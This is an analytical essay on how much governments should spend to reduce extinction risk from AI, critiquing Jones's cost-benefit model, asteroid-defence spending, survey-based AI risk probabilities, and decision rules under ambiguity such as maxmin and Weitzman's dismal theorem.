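The 180 comes from long regulatory practice. For the elasticity, Jones says only that 0.01 seems plausible.

A fuller answer requires a curve showing how the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and half of it cannot be removed at any price. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the other half, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.75%, and further spending would achieve progressively less. The danger arrives after ten years, and future generations count for nothing. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

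| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

Lashkari compared the short calculation, in which an elasticity of 0.01 implies spending about $1,000 per person, with the baseline, which implies nearly $14,000. Much of the difference comes from the elasticity, which is 0.275 at the baseline optimum.

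Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than the protection it buys. Jones approximates this condition as

ξ × *T* × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives, and WTP is the willingness to pay to eliminate all the removable risk. In the baseline, a 40-year-old has thirty years left when the danger arrives, and after discounting those years are worth about 120 times annual consumption. Half of the 1% risk is removable, so WTP is 0.6 of a year's GDP and the product ξ × *T* × WTP is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of spending were one-fifth as large, the product would drop to 0.6 and the best spending would be zero.

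### The baseline in dollars

The baseline fails an ordinary break-even test. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years, about $134,000 per person, lowers the risk by a third of a point, which is worth about $33,000. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good, each buy only about 40 cents' worth of protection, so diminishing returns don't explain the gap.

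The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but values life in single years of consumption, so a life counts for ten times too much relative to the money. His condition for spending nothing uses 0.6 of a year's GDP, which is only 0.06 of a decade's. Correcting this lowers the product in the condition from 3 to 0.3, so the baseline implies spending nothing.

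Large spending can still be justified after this correction, but only for governments that put the risk higher. The model multiplies the risk by the value of life, so counting life ten times over has the same effect as overstating the risk tenfold. Jones's answers for risks of 0.5% and 1% are therefore the correct answers for 5% and 10%. With his other assumptions unchanged, a government that puts the risk at 5% should spend 8.3% of GDP a year, one that puts it at 10% should spend 15.8%, and one that puts it below about 2.4% should spend nothing.

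The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites found median risk estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His conclusion holds at those estimates, but at a risk of 1%, spending is worthwhile only if the programme is more effective than in the baseline. For example, some spending would be worthwhile at 1% if a year's GDP removed 90% of the removable risk instead of half.

Jones used the same calibration in slides from August 2025. The paper later became a chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, and Jones still concludes in its abstract that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year. In the May 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) says it is easy to justify spending a third of 1%, or about $100 billion. This breaks even if each year's spending lowers the probability of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points, assuming a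 population of 340 million and a value of $10 million per life. That reduction is small, but someone still has to identify a programme that would achieve it.

### Simulations with unknown parameters

Jones treats the parameters as uncertain and ran 10 million simulations with different values. He drew the risk from between 0% and 2%, the share of that risk that can be removed from between 0% and 100%, and the value of life from between $5 million and $15 million. He also varied the effectiveness of spending and the time until the danger arrives. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. However, these runs use the same mismatched units as the baseline, and with matching units most of them would give zero.

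Jones's simulations represent ignorance about each parameter with a uniform distribution, which treats every value in the range as equally likely. This handles deep uncertainty by assuming one particular set of probabilities, and the results depend heavily on the limits of the range. A range of 0–2% excludes the survey's medians of 5% and 10%. When Jones extends the range to 10%, average best spending rises from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs with no spending falls from 33.1% to 12.8%.

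The estimate also depends on which quantity the analyst assumes is uniformly distributed. If all values are equally likely for the share of risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, they cannot also be equally likely for the cost of removing half the risk, because the first quantity determines the second and the two are not proportional. An analyst cannot choose between these assumptions on the basis of ignorance alone.

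Averaging the results has a further problem. Each run finds the best spending for a government that knows all the parameters, but a real government has to choose one amount without knowing them. In the example table, suppose the precaution has either a 1% or a 5% chance of averting a loss, and the two figures are equally credible. The best spending is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. The average is 1, which is not enough to buy the precaution. The government should instead average the probabilities, as Rendall's homeowner did. The result is 3%, which is high enough to justify buying the precaution.

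### What governments pay for asteroid defence

Jones calculates what a society ought to spend if it values preventing extinction as it values preventing individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) asks whether any society behaves this way, using asteroid defence as a test. Like an AI catastrophe, an asteroid could kill everyone, and one country's precautions protect other countries too. But astronomers have much better estimates of the probability of an impact, so deep uncertainty is a weaker excuse for low spending on asteroid defence.

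In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but provided little money at first. Serious work on deflection began in 2015. In 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of an asteroid that posed no threat to Earth but was large enough to destroy a city.

Chevalier estimates the value of an American life implied by US spending to reduce asteroid risk. The yearly probability of an asteroid impact that might end civilisation is about 1 in 700,000. The yearly probability of a smaller "city-killer" impact is about 1 in 20,000, and the United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface. Together these figures give a yearly risk of about 2.4 in a million that an impact destroys the country or a substantial part of it. She roughly guesses that American efforts have halved this risk, a reduction of 12 in a million over ten years. For a population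 of 340 million, that is equivalent to saving about 4,000 lives. At a generously estimated cost of $3 billion, the country paid about $0.75 million per life.

The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, the value of a 40-year-old's life ten years from now. If these figures are taken at face value, the United States spends as if its citizens' lives were worth a tenth of what its regulators assume.

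A buyer who pays $0.75 million for something may value it at more, so Chevalier assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that more money would have bought more protection at the same rate. Under that assumption, a country that valued lives at $7.5 million would have kept spending. She acknowledges that worse returns or continuing monitoring costs would raise the implied value, but still thinks spending is probably low. Her calculation also treats a city-killer asteroid as killing the whole population. Excluding these smaller asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still far below Jones's figure.

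Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, so public hostility does not explain the low spending. She suggests free riding may be part of the explanation, since a country can benefit from a deflected asteroid without paying for the mission. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, which roughly matches the lower value that European studies put on a life, and other countries spend almost nothing. Covid measures were different because they mainly protected the people who took them, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first.

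Free riding could be worse with AI because development is profitable. Chevalier warns that if the United States restricts its own AI industry, other countries may deliberately take more risk to gain an economic advantage. Jones's model leaves this out because it has a single decision maker. The best amount for the world to spend may therefore be much more than any one country is willing to pay.

Another possible explanation is that people do not value extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Chevalier considers whether they see it as less bad than that sum, but they may also see it as worse. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, an earlier paper, Jones notes that his method treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people feel that these differ, and he thinks this could justify more caution. We can't tell from asteroid budgets which view is right,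 because low spending may also result from free riding or from the public's difficulty in judging tiny probabilities.

### Many catastrophes, one budget

Longtermist philosophers emphasise the enormous number of people who will exist only if humanity avoids extinction. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue that this reasoning goes too far for public policy because it would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes than they do. They also think voters could accept a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, and that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy.

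Such a policy could be ambitious. At the standard value of a statistical life, cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $3.4 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States, without counting future generations.

A government also faces more than one possible catastrophe. If every 1% risk justified spending 5% of GDP a year, twenty such risks would take up all of GDP. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) concluded that judging each catastrophe separately can lead to bad policy, because averting any one of them may be worth the cost even when averting all of them is not.

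The society in the invented example, with relative risk aversion of 2, can illustrate this. Suppose it faces ten hazards, at most one of which can occur. Each has a 1% probability and would cause a loss of 80, and for 3.8 the society can buy a precaution that surely stops one of them. If that hazard were the only one, the precaution would be worth buying, because the most the society should pay is 3.85. All ten precautions cost 38. The most it should pay to eliminate all ten hazards is the *x* that solves

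1/(100 − *x*) = 0.90/100 + 0.10/20

which is about 28.6. A society that bought all ten would therefore be worse off than one that bought none. Each purchase leaves it poorer, so the next 3.8 hurts more.

Reducing one lethal risk can also make it more valuable to reduce another. Someone saved from an asteroid may still die in a nuclear war, so asteroid defence is more valuable when war is less likely. Jones notes that his model could include other dangers by discounting the future more heavily, although he expects the effect to be small if those dangers are small.

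### Benefits lost through delay

In a 2025 model, Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead and considers only how much to spend on making it safer. The model therefore leaves out the benefits that a precaution might prevent or postpone. Lashkari doubts that development and safety are so easy to separate, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development.

A 2023 draft of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) weighs the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction. In the simplest version, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as the extra growth outweighs the expected loss of life, which holds until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption (10% growth divided by 1% risk). Jones estimates that a year of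 life in the United States is currently worth about six times annual consumption. That ratio rises as people grow richer, so the risk eventually stops being worth taking.

How long society should use the AI depends on risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, society should use it for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With relative risk aversion of 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is about 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, the stopping point is five times annual consumption. This is already below the current value, so society should not use the AI at all.

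In a second version, the extinction risk occurs once, when society adopts AI, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth accepting. AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. In one case mortality stays at 1% a year, and in the other AI halves it, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Relative risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
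| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Additional wealth is worth less and less to people who already live well, so even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risks in the first column only to 7.1% and 2.6%. A longer life does not lose its value in the same way, because a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI. But the large figures in the second column depend on AI halving mortality, which Jones assumes in order to explore the consequences and does not try to prove.

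Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings only growth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, since extinction would destroy a long and valuable future. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk in Jones's calculation exceeds 90%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. In his simpler illustration, AI doubles everyone's lifespan and changes nothing else. Total welfare would double, so someone seeking to maximise it would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

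These calculations compare using AI with never using it, but a pause only postpones the benefits. If AI would cut yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, a one-year delay would cause extra deaths equal to about 0.5% of the population. If all deaths count equally and future generations are ignored, the pause prevents as many expected deaths as it causes when it lowers the probability of extinction by about half a percentage point. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while the risk can still be reduced, and Acemoglu and Lensman reach a similar conclusion for technologies whose harms are irreversible. According to an August 2025 correction to *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a post that extends Jones's model, a pause is optimal for some parameter values.

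Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes a stronger case for accepting risk. It compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough, and superintelligence might provide one. If it could extend a person's remaining life from 40 years to 400, even a 90% chance of immediate death would leave that person's life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting when his models include safety progress, discounting and the possibility that extra years are worth progressively less.

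For many parameter settings, Bostrom favours developing highly capable AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, a strategy that Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His calculation considers only people who already exist. In his introduction to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he left out the impersonal perspective, which would focus on minimising existential risk, and that other important factors would also affect the best timeline.

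The loss from delay depends on how soon the benefits would have arrived. Jones (2026) argues that economic growth depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so progress is limited by the "weak links" that AI cannot yet do. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, and he calculates that an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. Large gains require automating nearly all the weak links, but an attacker could do great harm by damaging just one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system. If that is right, an early pause could avoid serious dangers while giving up little growth.

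## When no single probability can be defended

In Jones's model, optimal spending can be zero or a large share of national income, depending on the assumed probability of extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments have no good reason to rely on the existing estimates. They do not object to forecasting such risks as an academic exercise, or in principle to giving unique events a probability.

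### The case against the estimates

They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways. The usual one is to count outcomes in a group of similar past cases, called a reference class, as Knight's insurers did for house fires. Nobody has a reference class for extinction by AI. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these helps much in judging whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

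Without past cases, a forecaster might calculate the risk from a theory. Researchers partly do this for asteroids. They extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and they use data from nuclear weapons tests to help estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin world agriculture. But an asteroid impact is a purely physical problem. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has an accepted theory of either.

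That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can back with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to AI extinction. They also argue that a track record cannot expose someone who exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. If the two forecast separate sets of events, each would need around a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of the better score under a standard scoring rule. (If both forecast the same events, the number falls to roughly a hundred thousand, which is still hopeless.)

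The same rule has no upper limit on its penalty for the opposite mistake, so a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens can never recover. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that unsure forecasters have a reason to report the higher end of their range. More precisely, they explain in a note, the best score comes from reporting the mean of the range, which a few high values pull upwards. This is less damaging than it sounds, because an expected-value calculation also needs the mean, as it did for Rendall's homeowner with two advisers.

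Their last argument, a political one, is that a state owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom, for instance by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, and that a forecaster's hunch is not an explanation.

### How far the estimates differ

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 experts on catastrophic risks, including about 30 on AI, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on mostly short-range political and economic questions. According to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants revised their forecasts in teams over four stages, with prizes for good written reasons. Nobody could check forecasts for 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants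 for predicting one another's forecasts.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Participants argued for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics, though these figures are for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, not specifically extinction.

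The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, so it is now mostly of historical interest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer to the main question about extinction doubled between the two rounds, and that the mean in the later round was 18.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a more recent survey, from May and June 2026, in which experts answered questions assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030.

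| Survey | Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
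| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

Most of these rows describe different events, so the table does not show a trend. The word "catastrophe" also covers very different things. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes even with pragmatic safeguards, but those risks included inequality and environmental harm.

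Finding out which expert to trust would not be enough either. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts made up about half the variation in forecasts across all their questions, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half.

The answers also depend on who is asked. Only 10% of those invited answered the 2024 survey, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a bias the other way, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research. The survey's leader defends its method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and thinks critics have underrated it. Self-selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the talks at a public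 event on the subject at Harvard, where organisers asked the audience nearly the same question.

By September 2026 the figure of 10% had become common in public debate. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", in an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Repeating the figure adds little evidence for it. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI language models the researchers' survey question, and warns that their answers probably echo published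 polls.

### Is an ignored probability a zero?

Defenders of the estimates reply that a government has to decide anyway, and that leaving a danger out of its reasoning means acting as if the danger had a probability of zero. In *Uncertainty*, Farber (2012) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. Farber calls a policy of ignoring all such harms "literally a recipe for disaster". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the milder point that subjective estimates remain useful to policymakers even though nobody has an objective one.

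Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act, but through policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes to limit people's freedom.

This works for some measures, such as better computer security at AI companies, which would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. But a costly precaution whose only benefit is to avert a catastrophe can never pass their test, however likely the catastrophe is. In the example table, Precaution yields 98 and Wait yields 100 if there is no hazard, and no evidence about the hazard could change that. For such precautions, the critics are right that the test amounts to assigning the catastrophe a probability of zero.

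But the critics also overstate their case. A society that declines to pay 2 to avert a loss of 80 may still take the danger seriously, because it has only acted as if the chance of averting the loss were below 2.5%.

One reader of the essay pointed out that authors who think nobody can estimate the risk also claim that restricting AI would probably increase it, though that claim is subject to the same uncertainty. Another observed that an estimate of doom does not show what a policy would achieve. Analysts can compare an asteroid defence programme with doing nothing, but it is unclear what "doing nothing" about AI would mean, because AI companies try to make their systems controllable in the ordinary course of business. The break-even test requires the probability that a precaution averts the loss, which none of the medians in the table provides.

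### Dark speculation

Some researchers would rather improve the estimates than abandon them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem starts before anyone assigns a probability, because analysts have not imagined many of the harms that AI might cause. The paper divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Analysts who learn only from experience see just the first group.

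Their remedy has a division of labour. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes, including what causes them and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, then estimate how likely each story is and how much it would cost. Decision makers combine the results into summary statistics, and the process repeats, so that more catastrophes move from the unimagined group to the imagined one. In the simplest mathematical version, total losses over a period are the sum

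X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t* and each Z is the loss from one of them. Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to restrain alarm as well as complacency, since an underwriter can give a vivid but implausible story a low probability.

They take their model from terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US government asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb containing radioactive caesium had exploded at a particular corner in Atlanta, and specified the amount of explosive and the wind. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack had happened, but insurers know which buildings they cover and roughly what it costs to close them.

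The precedent supports only half of the proposal. The question in the Atlanta exercise was what the bomb would cost if it went off, and an underwriter can answer that without knowing how likely an explosion is. For an AI catastrophe, the underwriters would also have to estimate the probability, and they have no better reference class than anyone else. A list of stories also leaves out whatever nobody has imagined, so the total probability may be too low. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot eliminate deep ambiguity. A careful underwriter might well report a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and the government would then need a decision rule that works with ranges.

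### Choosing with a set of probabilities

Economists have developed several decision rules that replace the single probability distribution with the set of all distributions consistent with the evidence. The best-known is *maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. As Heal and Millner explain it, the analyst calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set, then picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

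In the example, suppose the chance of a hazard that the precaution would stop is somewhere between 0 and *a*, the chance of one that it would not stop is between 0 and *b*, and any combination is possible. With wealth as the measure of utility, the lowest expected values are:

Precaution: 98 − 80*b*

Wait: 100 − 80*a* − 80*b*

The unstoppable hazard causes the same loss under both options, so *b* drops out. The rule selects precaution exactly when 80*a* is more than 2, that is, when *a* is above 2.5%. This is the break-even probability again, but the rule compares it only with the top of the range. A government that thinks the chance lies between 0 and 3% should buy the precaution, just as if it knew the chance was 3%.

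The result depends on letting the two hazards vary separately. Suppose instead that experts agree only that the total chance of catastrophe is at most 10%, and have no idea whether the precaution would prevent it. Precaution's lowest expected value is then 98 − 8 = 90, if it prevents nothing, and Wait's is 100 − 8 = 92. Wait now wins, and would do so however high the limit on the total chance was. If the set contains every possible distribution, the rule becomes pure maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes, 18 for Precaution and 20 for Wait. Using a very cautious rule can therefore mean rejecting a precaution because it might not work.

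Heal and Millner report work with Simon Dietz showing that in climate economics, too, dislike of this kind of uncertainty can raise or lower the best level of emissions cuts, depending on the details. In their simulations with a standard climate-economy model, doubt about climate sensitivity made cuts more valuable, in some cases much more.

A rule that depends only on the top of the range also gives great power to whoever decides which estimates go into the set. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists individual estimates of AI doom, including 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and several between 10% and 25%. If the set had to include all of them, Yampolskiy's estimate alone would determine the policy. Narayanan and Kapoor could then repeat their original question and ask what justifies including any particular number in the set.

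### Weighing the pessimistic estimate

Barrieu and Sinclair-Desgagné (2012), in *Economic Policy when Models Disagree*, object that maxmin represents an extreme dislike of uncertainty. Farber offers a compromise, which he calls the α-precautionary principle. It gives a weight α, between 0 and 1, to the most pessimistic estimate and the remaining weight to the most optimistic one. In the example the optimistic estimate is that there is no hazard at all, so the weighted values are:

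Precaution: 98 − 80α*b*

Wait: 100 − 80α*a* − 80α*b*

Precaution wins when *a* is above 2.5%/α. When α is 1, the rule is maxmin expected utility and the threshold is 2.5%. With equal weights the threshold rises to 5%, and with α below 2.5% no hazard could justify the purchase. If the range does not start at zero, its lower, optimistic end also affects the choice. For the range of 1% to 5% that Sunstein expects regulators to defend, Precaution wins if α is above 0.375.

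A stricter rule is to choose an option only when it is better under every distribution in the set. If *a* is below 2.5%, Wait is better under all of them. Once *a* passes 2.5%, Precaution is better under some, so the rule selects neither option. It can never select Precaution here, because the range starts at zero, where Wait is better.

| Highest chance of a stoppable hazard | Maxmin expected utility | Equal weights (α = 0.5) | Agreement across the set |
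|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 3% | Precaution | Wait | No verdict |
| 10% | Precaution | Precaution | No verdict |

It may be honest to give no verdict, but a government that receives none still does something, usually waiting. Barrieu and Sinclair-Desgagné add that many policies can pass this kind of test, including some that do badly in particular scenarios.

Farber's own examples are simpler than the formula above, because they weigh outcomes directly and leave out probabilities. He sets the cost of inaction on climate change at

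α × harm in the worst case + (1 − α) × harm in the best case

In Farber's first example, α, the weight on the worst case, is 0.5. If the worst case is a loss of $1 trillion and the best case is no harm, society should pay up to $500 billion to avoid the risk. He then tries a very optimistic α of 0.01, with a best case in which warming brings a benefit of $1 trillion and a worst case in which the world economy collapses at a cost of $1,000 trillion. Inaction still costs about $9 trillion. (He bases the worst case on a figure of $10¹⁶, which is $10,000 trillion, so the answer should be about $99 trillion.) He reaches a different conclusion about nanotechnology because its best case includes better cancer treatments and cheap clean energy. He would restrict uses that expose the public until more is known about the risks, but he would not hold back research in general.

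Used this way, α functions like a probability. Giving collapse a 1% weight produces the same number as giving it a 1% chance, so an official who cannot defend the probability needs some other defence for the weight. Farber argues that α expresses an attitude, how far a society should lean towards hope or fear. Politicians and voters can understand that question, and an oversight agency could set a standard value so that departments don't each choose their own. This seems fair, but the climate answer changed elevenfold when one exponent was corrected, which suggests that the choice of worst case can matter as much as the attitude.

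Heal and Millner describe two other compromises. In the smooth ambiguity model, the analyst gives every distribution in the set a subjective weight, and the calculation penalises options whose expected utility varies a lot across the set. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from a best guess and give less influence to distributions further from it. Both rules prevent one extreme estimate from deciding everything. However, the first requires weights and the second a trusted best guess, which are close to what the decision maker lacked to begin with.

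### Ellsberg's urns

All these rules treat an unknown probability differently from a known one. Many people do the same, as Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 with imaginary bets. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether the prize is for drawing a red ball or a black one.

No single probability can explain both choices. The first choice implies that drawing red from the second urn is less than 50% likely, and the second choice implies the same of black, yet the two chances must add up to 100%. Economists call this preference for known odds *ambiguity aversion*. Maxmin expected utility easily accounts for it, because the second urn might contain no balls of the winning colour, whichever colour that is. Experts can show this pattern too. Heal and Millner report that, in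 an adapted version of the test, some climate scientists' beliefs about climate sensitivity did not fit any subjective probabilities.

Theorists have long disagreed about whether these people are making a mistake. Savage used a few plausible axioms about choice to argue for treating people as if they assign probabilities, and the choices between urns violate one of those axioms. Many economists therefore consider ambiguity aversion a common error of judgement, but Ellsberg thought it could be reasonable.

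### Refusing free information

Bayesians hold that a rational chooser needs a single probability distribution and should update it as evidence arrives. They object on practical grounds to rules that use sets of distributions, arguing that such rules can lead people to turn down free information and abandon their own plans.

Suppose, in the example table, that everyone agrees the chance of a stoppable hazard is exactly 2%, and leave the other hazard aside. Wait is worth 98.4 and Precaution 98, so maxmin recommends waiting. Now a free report is due, which is equally likely to be red or green, but nobody knows how the colours relate to the hazard. If all the danger goes with red, a red report raises the chance to 4% and a green one lowers it to zero. If all the danger goes with green, the reverse is true. So after a report of either colour, the chance lies between 0 and 4%. The top of that range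 is above 2.5%, so maxmin recommends Precaution whichever colour arrives.

The society would have planned to wait whatever colour the report showed, but once the report arrives, the society buys in either case, although the danger cannot be 4% in both. It would pay up to 0.4 to stop the report from arriving. A Bayesian never has a reason to do this, because they can ignore free information that turns out to be useless.

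Defenders of sets reply that the society could make a complete plan before the report and stick to it. That avoids the loss, but in practice a later government would have to follow a plan that the same rule now rejects. Another reply, from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, is to build the original set so that choices before and after the report always agree. In the example, the set would have to allow a 4% chance after either colour, and hence 4% overall. The society would then buy the precaution straight away, which is consistent but discards the one figure that everyone accepted.

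A bolder response is to deny that consistency matters most. Heal and Millner note that Savage recommended his theory only for "small worlds", in which people can foresee the consequences of each choice. They compare the conflict between consistency and honesty about poor information to the conflict between liberty and equality in politics, where reasonable people weigh the two virtues differently. In 2009 *Economics and Philosophy* devoted much of an issue to the argument, with Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein making the case against ambiguity-averse rules, but the dispute continued.

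For precautions, the objection is strongest when new evidence could move the top of the probability range across the break-even point. A government whose range runs from 0 to 10% would buy the precaution before seeing the report, and would change its mind afterwards only if the report lowered the top of its range below the break-even point of 2.5%.

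## Very small probabilities and unlimited losses

The break-even probability of a precaution falls as the loss it averts grows. If the precaution costs 2, the break-even probability is 2.5% for a loss of 80, 0.025% for a loss of 8,000, and one in 40 billion for a loss of 80 billion. If nothing limits the loss, any probability above zero justifies the precaution. A government that reasons this way no longer has to argue about probability ranges, but it has no grounds for refusing any precaution against any disaster that someone can describe.

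Weitzman showed that very small probabilities of unlimited losses can dominate the results of a standard economic model. Philosophers have found the same problem in the rule of maximising expected value.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) imagined a society that exists in two periods, now and about two centuries from now. He asked how much present consumption it should give up for one extra unit of consumption guaranteed in the second period. His "dismal theorem" states that, under fairly general conditions, this amount has no upper limit.

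The argument starts with the natural logarithm of future consumption, which falls by 1 each time consumption shrinks to about 37% of its previous level. If this logarithm follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known spread, an extra unit of future consumption has a finite value, which economists routinely calculate.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and their estimate may be too low. If they average over all the spreads that the data allow, they get a Student's t curve instead of a normal one. The two curves are nearly the same in the middle. With about eleven observations, the chance of a result at least one standard deviation below the average is 17% on the t curve and 16% on the normal curve. The chance of a result at least ten standard deviations below is about one in a million on the t curve and one in 10²³ on the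 normal curve. The t curve has a fat tail, as does the distribution of warming that Weitzman used in his later work.

The last step uses marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption. With relative risk aversion of 2, marginal utility is 1/*c*² at consumption *c*, so it rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Each time the logarithm of consumption falls by 1, marginal utility is multiplied by about 7.4, while the probability far out in the fat tail hardly changes. Worse outcomes therefore add more and more to the average, and the expected value of the extra unit is infinite.

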